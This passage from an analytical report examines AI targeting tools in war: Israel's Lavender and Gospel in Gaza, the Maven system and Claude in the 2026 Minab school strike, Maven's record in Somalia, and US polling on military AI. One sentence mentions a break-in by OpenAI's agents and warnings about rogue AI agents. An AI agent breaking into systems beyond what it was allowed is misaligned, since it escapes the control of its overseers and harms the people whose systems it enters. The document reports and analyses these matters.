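IDF (2024), a longer statement that the military updated in October 2026, presents both tools as aids to analysts. Gospel suggests buildings that deserve a closer look. An analyst must then examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians in that case. Neither tool can be the only basis for choosing a target.

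Much of the statement is compatible with what the officers said, because it describes the army's rules rather than how staff applied them. An army can require an independent examination of every target while its staff, under pressure to produce more, spend 20 seconds on each. The IDF has published no records showing how long its analysts took in autumn 2023.

The IDF's denial that it uses any system to predict who is a terrorist is harder to believe. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Washington Post that it scored each person on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. +972 also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which a colonel who headed an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, explained how a system found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said.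 *Intelligence Video raises doubt over IDF denial it finds targets using AI* (Davies and McKernan, 2024) reports on what seems to be the same talk.

UPI (2024) questioned the army's other claim, that its database of suspected Hamas members is not a list of targets. Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so the database is in effect a list of potential targets.

The IDF also spoke more proudly of its software before the criticism began. In November 2023 it announced that Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". It later said that the tools cannot generate targets on their own.

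### AI or the rules?

The death toll from this sort of bombing is the number of targets hit multiplied by the average number of people killed at each. AI mainly affected the number of targets, while the rules on civilian deaths mainly affected how many people died at each. Because the two factors multiply, we can't sensibly assign AI a percentage of the blame, but we can ask what would have happened with only the AI or only those rules.

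B. described something close to a test of this. After about a week of war, the army cut the limit for a junior suspect from 15 civilians to five. This made it "really difficult for us to attack", B. said, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. They had plenty of suspects, but the stricter rule kept them from using the list as they had before. Peter Gersten, deputy commander of the US forces fighting Islamic State, said that their limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command.

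The permissive rules also led to deaths in attacks that had little to do with AI. +972 Magazine's *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels* reports that the army accepted "triple-digit numbers" of civilian deaths when hunting senior commanders underground without knowing exactly where they were. The army did not need Lavender to identify these commanders. In the first five days of the war, half of the targets were what the army calls power targets, such as tower blocks and public buildings. Sources said the army hit these to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas.

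The case for blaming AI rests on the supply of targets. *A mass assassination factory* gives the number of targets that Israel attacked in each of its wars in Gaza, from which the daily rates follow:

| Period | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
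| 2023, first 5 days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

According to intelligence sources, the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day in 2014 and 2021 and ran out of targets with military value within a few weeks. In 2023 it attacked three or four times as many a day and kept going. The New York Times found that the army used up much of its database of vetted targets within days, then adopted an unproven AI system to find more.

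The bombing was fastest in the first five days, then averaged about 410 targets a day over the next thirty. The targets that AI found during the war therefore seem to have sustained the bombing more than they sped it up. AI may also have contributed to the early burst, since the army had been using it for years to build its stock of targets. The army's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that the system produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had previously sometimes found only 50 a year in Gaza.

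AI's contribution is clearest in the attacks on junior suspects in their homes. "We didn't know who the junior operatives were," B. said, because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Without Lavender or something like it, the army could not have compiled a list of tens of thousands of such people in a few weeks. Many of these strikes pass the causal test for an AI warning shot, even though a person approved each one.

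It is less clear how much AI raised the death toll. The officers disagreed about how long the mass attacks on junior suspects lasted. One said they lasted only a week or two, while another said the list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks into the war. The army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and by then the bombing had already killed more than 1,900 children. The approval cannot explain those deaths, though Gospel was already in use.

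Israel's leaders might also have found other things to bomb. Ben Daniel retells the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had hit only 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings.

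Air forces destroyed whole cities long before computers could suggest targets, so Ben Daniel goes too far in concluding that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. The essay's argument that AI made the bombing look lawful is more convincing. A government that wants widespread destruction but has lawyers in its strike rooms needs a reason for each attack, and software can supply thousands of reasons.

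AI also made killing easier for the people who approved it. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," B. said. "And that made it easier." Keeping grieving soldiers away from such decisions has some merit, but Lavender's lists went to officers who were also grieving and had orders to find more targets.

The IDF told the Washington Post that its AI tools had reduced harm to civilians and made targeting more accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, says machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but it found no sign that anyone was correcting the model while it was in use. Even if a tool makes the average strike more accurate, it could still increase deaths by making many more strikes possible.

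*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026) puts more of the blame on the software and argues that Lavender itself violates the laws of war. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. These are good reasons to distrust Lavender's scores, but the army knew about the errors and chose to accept them. A stricter army could have used the same scores only to decide whom to investigate.

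### What followed the Lavender story

The story came out on 3 April 2024, and news outlets worldwide covered it within a day. Fortune (2024) observed that warnings about AI in war had mostly concerned "Terminator-style autonomous weapons", and that Israel had reportedly shown another danger. The White House spokesman John Kirby said the United States was looking into the report but had not verified it, according to a Reuters story in Dawn. On 5 April the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by the reports and that algorithms should not make life-and-death decisions about families.

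On 1 April, Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. By 5 April the army had dismissed two officers, and Israel had promised to let more aid into Gaza after pressure from President Biden. The Lavender story, published the same week, led to no comparable dismissals or promises.

Part of the reason may be that the practice it exposed had mostly ended. Abraham's sources said the army was no longer generating large numbers of junior targets to bomb at home. They cited American pressure, a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the fact that most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, but not worries about AI.

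Lawyers and human rights groups kept examining the subject after the initial news coverage. Later that April, *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, tried to reconcile the officers' account with the army's. By the time Human Rights Watch published its findings in September, the debate was mostly among specialists.

In Israel, the mainstream site Ynetnews reported the officers' claims, including the pressure on them to find more targets. But the country had reacted more strongly in 2002, when the air force killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehade with a one-ton bomb, along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. The public uproar led the army to use a much smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders the next year, and they escaped. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army was willing to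 kill more civilians in a strike on a low-ranking suspect than had died in the Shehade bombing.

In September 2026, the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presented testimony from 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Its title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's articles. Abraham and Szor say that the army killed civilians intentionally, not just carelessly, and that a militant's presence in a house was often incidental.

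In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026), Zlochin objects that the film misrepresents a system designed to limit casualties, and doubts that its witnesses saw the decisions they describe. An analyst who identifies a target may not hear a commander's reasons for striking it, but the officers had to apply the limits on civilian deaths themselves, so they would have known what the limits were. By early December, when the film was about to be released worldwide, Netanyahu was demanding criminal indictments over it, according to Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026).

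### Technology companies and newer tools

In a recorded talk in July 2024, an Israeli colonel disclosed that the army was using Amazon's cloud service and AI tools from Microsoft and Google, according to Dawn's *Israeli army utilises tech giants to store data for its incursion*. Google has said that its contract with the Israeli government is not aimed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

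That September, however, Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200 after the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. The Hebrew article *After the Storm Around the IDF and 8200* (Adelson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft also announced tighter human rights controls, stricter checks on its dealings with security agencies around the world, and new ways for employees to raise concerns.

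In this case, reports of harm led Microsoft to change its policy. But the complaint it acted on was about mass surveillance, and the company did not conclude that AI targeting was too dangerous to support. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that Microsoft's restrictions have also complicated the US prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October attack, by making recordings harder to authenticate.

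Israel's military has continued to adopt AI. All Israel News describes language tools, modelled on systems like GPT, that sort and analyse Arabic social media. Reservists who work for Google, Microsoft and Meta have helped develop AI for Unit 8200 at a centre called "The Studio". By the 2026 war with Iran, the army was promoting a "digital brain" that gives headquarters, pilots and soldiers in the field the same data. The colonel who heads the unit responsible for the system called it "a game changer" in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*.

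## Was AI to blame for the strike on the school in Minab?

AI was at most partly to blame. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military thought the site was a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, because its target database was years out of date. People had failed to correct the record long before the Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack. But Maven may have left them less time to notice the mistake, and some of them reportedly expected the software to detect it.

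### How the school became a target

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stands on land that used to be part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. It is less than 100 yards from a Guard naval installation, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Satellite images studied by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The site had separate entrances by early 2016, and an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which drew on a Washington Post analysis. By 2018, a satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

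At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but never updated the database. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

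The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, had not treated Iran's navy as a priority. It had paid more attention to Iran's missiles and to China and North Korea, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. President Trump then made the navy one of the main targets of the war, so planners needed records that the agency had neglected.

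Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the Middle East, used the agency's outdated information to create coordinates for the strike, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN story carried by KSL. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, an account summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). None of the military's civilian-harm specialists assessed the site before the strike.

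The missiles were Tomahawks, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Just Security reports that weapons experts matched photographs of missile fragments to Tomahawk parts, and that a video shows a Tomahawk hitting the naval base next door on the same day. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security describes three strikes.

### How many people died?

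The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian harm in war, reports at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

Earlier figures were mostly higher. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 deaths, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. But a separate UN communication in July gave 168 as the minimum total death toll, so somebody may have mistaken the total for the number of children. The best estimate is probably 157, since the UN mission and Airwars had months to check. Their agreement adds less support than two independent counts would, though, because Airwars last updated its entry after the mission had reported and may have used its count.

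### An inquiry known through leaks

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Erfan, but Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. By 11 March officials were telling reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the US military at fault. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and needed more examination. Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. The report was still unpublished in late October.

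Almost everything the public knows about the inquiry's view of AI therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters, mostly at Bloomberg. These officials were in a position to know, but they also chose what to leak. For example, an official who had opposed cuts to the civilian-harm teams would have a reason to emphasise those cuts.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects such as vehicles. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, describes its history in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Google was the first big partner. After it declined to renew its contract, the data company Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines about 179 data feeds from sources such as satellites, drones and intercepted signals.

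Suppose an officer wants to attack naval sites in southern Iran. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use Maven to list targets of a chosen type and rank them by importance. The system also identifies the unit best placed to attack each one and proposes a route and a weapon. The officer chooses by clicking on a screen. After the attack, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. If the underlying record mislabels a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, the school can appear on the list beside real bases.

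Anthropic's Claude became part of this system in late 2024. Accounts of its role differ. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scans and summarises documents. The New York Times reports that it works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Manson says that language models speed up decisions but do not find targets in images. The Decoder describes the largest role, reporting that Claude, within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces also hit about that many targets in the first 24 hours, so The Decoder may have confused the targets attacked with those Claude suggested.

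Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not know what Claude did at Minab. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports on a Bloomberg interview in which he called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that this kind of use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

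### How accurate is Maven?

The first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures come from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The danger depends on what "accuracy" means here, because mistaking donkey carts for trucks could get people killed, whereas failing to detect trucks mainly makes a model less useful.

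Human analysts were not very accurate either. Manson describes five people who, before Maven, stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. In Afghanistan, Maven began to detect people whom human screeners had overlooked. The models also improved as engineers retrained them. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the models performed poorly with snow and tanks, so US forces gathered new images and had companies retrain the software overnight.

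Detecting an object correctly is also much easier than knowing whether it is a lawful target. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a survivor named Barakat, who said he was on his way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is true, the attack was a terrible mistake even though Maven had correctly detected a vehicle.

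Detection was probably not the problem at Minab. The school was a fixed site already in a database, and Albergotti's sources said that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Better detection of tanks, for example, would not have exposed the error in an old military record, but software that compared the record with a recent satellite image might have exposed it.

### Old data, hurried people or trusted software?

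Officials initially blamed "human error in wartime", telling The New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology", as Klare reports.

Albergotti, writing for the news site Semafor, heard much the same from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. The compound was probably on a list of targets that the US military had built over decades, with lawyers checking it. People should have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike. But a reviewer who had outdated information and had not compared new satellite photos with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. Albergotti argues that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

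This is a good argument for giving the military better software, but Maven, the software it had, might still have made the outcome worse even though a different AI tool could have prevented it. Albergotti's sources were also partly describing how the military normally chooses such targets, and they did not know whether anyone had requested an extra check of the images of Minab.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026), a law professor at the University of Richmond, argues that blaming AI would distract people from the senior officials who removed the military's safeguards. Crootof thinks that bad data probably led to the strike and that AI makes bad data more dangerous, because AI spreads errors faster and people tend to defer to it. But the military already knew how to manage those risks. Starting in 2022, it adopted a plan for reducing civilian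 harm and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts.

Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, published in September, gives the software a larger role. Its sources blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. Maven had cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much, and some reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan, whose newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, reports this under the headline that the Pentagon blames AI, but the article also gives the other two causes.

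Palantir told Bloomberg that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. That may fairly describe what it had agreed to provide. But if officers thought Maven checked the intelligence, and Palantir thought officers did, a bad record could go unchecked. Palantir has since added a feature that looks for such errors.

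The staff cuts may have mattered more than the software. Central Command's civilian-harm team had gone from ten people to one. Even ten people could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in a day, since each person, working without sleep, would have had about 14 minutes per target. But with a few weeks' notice, they could have checked every target on the existing list against maps and recent images, starting with those in towns.

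CNN's sources gave an account that is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, the problem was almost the opposite of automation bias, or trusting software too much, because staff overrode the software's warnings. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or if they indicated only that a record was old and not that it looked wrong. The unpublished report could presumably clear this up.

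CNN's account would also make the strike look less like an innocent mistake. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of ...". Crootof, writing before the mission reported, thought that nobody should be criminally liable for an accident if nobody acted wilfully. Officers who dismissed repeated warnings that the record was unreliable have a much weaker defence than officers who never knew.

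David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a human had made the final decision. He is probably right. Bloomberg did not report that Maven had ordered or carried out the attack. But as with Lavender in Gaza, we can know that a person approved a strike without knowing how long they spent reviewing it or what they looked at.

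The missiles might have hit the school even without Maven, because the database would still have listed a military site and several human reviews had already failed to correct it. More time might only have led to another failed review. But without software like Maven, Central Command might have had to attack fewer targets on the first day. It could have put off attacking a small naval site for a week, and by then parents might have been keeping their children at home. AI probably made little difference if planners had already chosen Minab for the first day in a war plan written without Maven. The case against AI is much stronger if planners added Minab in the final rush because Maven recommended it.

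### A thousand targets in a day

The White House said that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. That is about 342 a day, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel attacked in the first five weeks in Gaza. But the campaign against Iran began faster, with US forces hitting 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, and about 6,000 in the first ten days. They averaged about 250 a day over the remaining four weeks. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

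Nobody outside the military knows how many targets were wrong. If 1% of the 13,000 targets were wrong, that would be 130 in 38 days, an average of between three and four a day, with ten on the first day. The White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, but the school in Minab was not. If Minab had been the only mistake, the error rate would have been less than 0.01%. That would be remarkably low, and The New York Times and others reported damage to other civilian facilities. Most strikes on wrong targets would have killed far fewer people than a strike on a full school, though, and some would have hit empty buildings.

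Speed does not necessarily raise the error rate, but it leaves people less time to learn from the first mistake. If US forces had attacked the same 13,000 targets over a year with the same 1% error rate, they would still have made 130 mistakes. But after discovering that an old record had led to an attack on a school, commanders could have suspended strikes on other sites with old records. At the pace of the first day, US forces would have hit hundreds more targets before anyone could do that.

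### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia deadlier?

One disaster cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse on average. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to answer that question using evidence from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Somalia suited this work because Airwars had long kept records of alleged US strikes there and the first Maven models were trained on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts.

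Shabibi compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled. Roughly two thirds of the increase came from more strikes and one third from deadlier ones. Before Maven, there were 0.39 civilian deaths per strike. At that rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike.

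The military wanted Maven to find more targets and speed up attacks, so the increase in strikes fits its purpose. But shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened the requirement for strikes there of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. At about the same time, it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to use private contractors more. These changes could have produced the whole increase without AI.

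The rise in the proportion of strikes that harmed civilians, from one in seven to slightly more than one in five, could also be chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, and with so few cases, random variation could easily produce a difference of this size. The death counts are even more sensitive to chance, because one strike on a crowded house can add many deaths. They are also minimum counts from alleged strikes, so if local reporting improved between the two periods, the later count would be higher even if the same number of people died.

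Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the figures from Somalia do not rule out these benefits either, because strikes under the looser rules might have killed even more civilians without Maven. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from these figures.

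A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes conducted under the same rules without it. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and may be unable to. In March 2026, a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

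## How have the public and governments reacted so far?

Polls give little sign that AI's part in these wars has alarmed the public. Before US missiles hit the school in Minab, most Americans already opposed letting machines decide whom to kill. No poll shows that opposition grew after that strike or after a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. UN and Red Cross leaders have made increasingly urgent calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they began calling for one years before these incidents. In November 2026, Russia and the United States kept negotiations from starting. One fairly clear effect of the Minab strike was US Central Command's decision to tighten its targeting and use more AI to check targets.

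### What Americans told pollsters

Four polls asked Americans about AI in war between late February and late March 2026. The earliest was *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The polling firm Morning Consult interviewed 1,976 adults online for it on 25 February, three days before the Minab strike. Morning Consult also surveyed 2,200 adults on 6–8 March for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants more safeguards on AI. YouGov polled for the Economist on 6–9 March. Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

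| Poll | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Should a human always make the final decision before any use of lethal force? | 79% yes |
| ARI, 6–8 March | Do you support requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered military system can take a life? | 72% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov, 6–9 March | Should AI companies be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, or should the military use them any way it wants? | 44% companies, 25% military |
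| Quinnipiac University Poll, 19–23 March | Do you support the military using AI to select military targets? | 36% support, 51% oppose |

In ITIF's poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. 21% of adults wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% preferred to research them without deploying them.

Some of these opinions don't seem firmly held, though. In the same poll, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons, partly to defend against enemies who might use them. In ARI's poll, 29% agreed that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, although only 13% opposed requiring human approval.

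Americans disagree more about AI that selects targets. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, while Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. Adults born after 1996 opposed it by 69% to 24%, and those born before 1946 narrowly supported it. Quinnipiac didn't specify what role a person would play, so some respondents might have pictured an officer reviewing a list of targets and others a weapon acting on its own. Quinnipiac also conducted the poll three weeks into a war that a Republican president had started, so some answers may have reflected opinions of that war.

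Requiring a human to make the final decision is the most popular safeguard, but it would have done little to prevent the worst incidents. People formally approved the strikes that Lavender made possible in Gaza, and a person probably made the final decision at Minab. Someone who told ITIF that a human should always decide could conclude that the military followed that rule in either case, so we can't infer from the 79% that four in five Americans would find those strikes alarming. Quinnipiac asked about something much closer to what happened, and a bare majority objected.

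### Did opinion change after the incidents?

The best way to see whether an incident changed public opinion would be to ask the same question about AI in war shortly before and after it. No pollster seems to have done this for Minab or Zaporizhzhia. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question on target selection.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from ITIF's poll, taken before Minab, and ARI's, taken the week after. Support for human control was 79% in the first and 72% in the second. The seven-point difference is more than chance would explain, since its margin of error is about three points. But the questions were not equivalent, because ITIF asked about a principle, while ARI asked about a legal-sounding requirement and recorded 15% as not sure.

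*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), a Reuters story on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, reports that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Three weeks later, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% considered it bad for society, according to WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026). Nearly a fifth of the country is unlikely to have changed its mind in three weeks, but differences in wording can easily produce a gap that large.

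ARI also polled too early to catch a reaction to AI's role at Minab. Its poll ran on 6–8 March, before officials had told reporters that the US military was at fault. Officials had done so by the time Quinnipiac's interviewers started calling, but were playing down the role of new technology, and Bloomberg's account of how staff relied on Maven came out only in September. The spring polls might therefore have picked up a reaction to the war or to the children's deaths, but they are unlikely to have picked up a reaction to the software.

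Pollsters have repeated more general questions about AI. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Almost eleven months of that period came before Minab. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose over the period, from 56% to 70%, so concern about jobs is at least as plausible a reason for the growing pessimism as concern about war.

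The period from March to September is better evidence of how the public reacted to Zaporizhzhia. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, put the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own lives at 53%, little changed since March. In those six months, news outlets had reported Ukraine's test of autonomous drones near Bakhmut and the deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If those stories frightened many people, they did not make them more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. They could still have become more worried about AI in war, which the question did not cover.

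Reuters/Ipsos did find a small rise in its figure for AI's negative impact, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since it started asking in March. The New York Times disclosed the Zaporizhzhia drone's autonomy in late August, so the timing roughly fits. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points, so the rise could be chance. There was also a lot of other AI news in those weeks, including public calls from AI companies for slower development.

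Polls like these might also miss a real reaction because so many people already wanted a human to decide. An incident could make them care much more, perhaps enough to write to a senator, without changing their answers to the poll.

### How much attention did people pay?

Salience is how much attention people pay to an event and how much weight they give it. Opinion polls may not capture this, since someone may tell a pollster that machines should never kill without approval and then not think about the subject again for a year. Counts of news stories, web searches or protesters would measure salience more directly, but few exist for these incidents, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

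Surveys that list dangers are a poor way to learn which one people would name unprompted. ITIF asked people how concerned they were about six dangers, and between 53% and 56% were "very concerned" about each. Online tracking and AI-controlled weapons that fire without human involvement both got 54%. The margin of error was two points, so the six dangers were effectively tied.

By the autumn, news reports on polls mostly covered civilian dangers. The ABC, Post and Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October found that 73% saw a high risk of AI being used to hack into secure systems, and 65% feared significant job losses. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans told the AP-NORC poll that the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Human control could apply to weapons, but also to chatbots or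 self-driving cars. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. An army that bombs homes from a list made by the AI system Lavender fits the more common fear, so more people may be thinking about AI in war than the headlines suggest. But respondents could just as well have been thinking of criminals or government surveillance.

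Quinnipiac and Reuters cited other AI concerns when they wrote about the polls. Quinnipiac introduced its September results with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reuters mentioned jobs, cybersecurity, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic and a break-in by OpenAI's agents, but not the drone, although the New York Times had published its story less than a month before.

I would not put too much weight on the polls, because people may worry about battlefield AI without pollsters asking about it. Reporters and UN investigators spent months on Minab, but the deaths of 123 children would have made news whether or not AI was involved. The possibility that software helped cause those deaths seems to have received little attention.

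### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the week of the Minab strike, the Pentagon and Anthropic were publicly fighting over what AI should be allowed to do in war. The Pentagon wanted to use AI tools for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld a designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

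Pollsters began asking about the dispute immediately. ITIF commissioned its survey because of it. ARI asked what the government should do about an AI company that refuses such uses, and YouGov asked who should set the limits. ARI's survey began six days after the strike, but none of its ten questions mentioned Iran or the school.

When ITIF's pollsters explained the choice, 53% of people said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. YouGov found a sharper party split after the dispute became public. Democrats favoured letting companies set restrictions by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favoured the military by 47% to 24%.

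Few people were following closely, though. In ITIF's poll, 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, while 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all". Awareness may have grown since that early poll, but in ARI's March poll, 31% were still unsure what the government should do with a company that refused, and 41% wanted the government to negotiate. More people wanted to ban such a company from doing business in the United States (16%) than to make it allow the uses (12%), which would be odd if respondents had thought hard about military readiness.

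The dispute seems to have mattered more to politicians, companies and pollsters than to the average voter. It still drew more attention than AI's role at Minab did at the time. But even a complete victory for Anthropic would not have kept Claude out of Maven, because that use did not break the company's policies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

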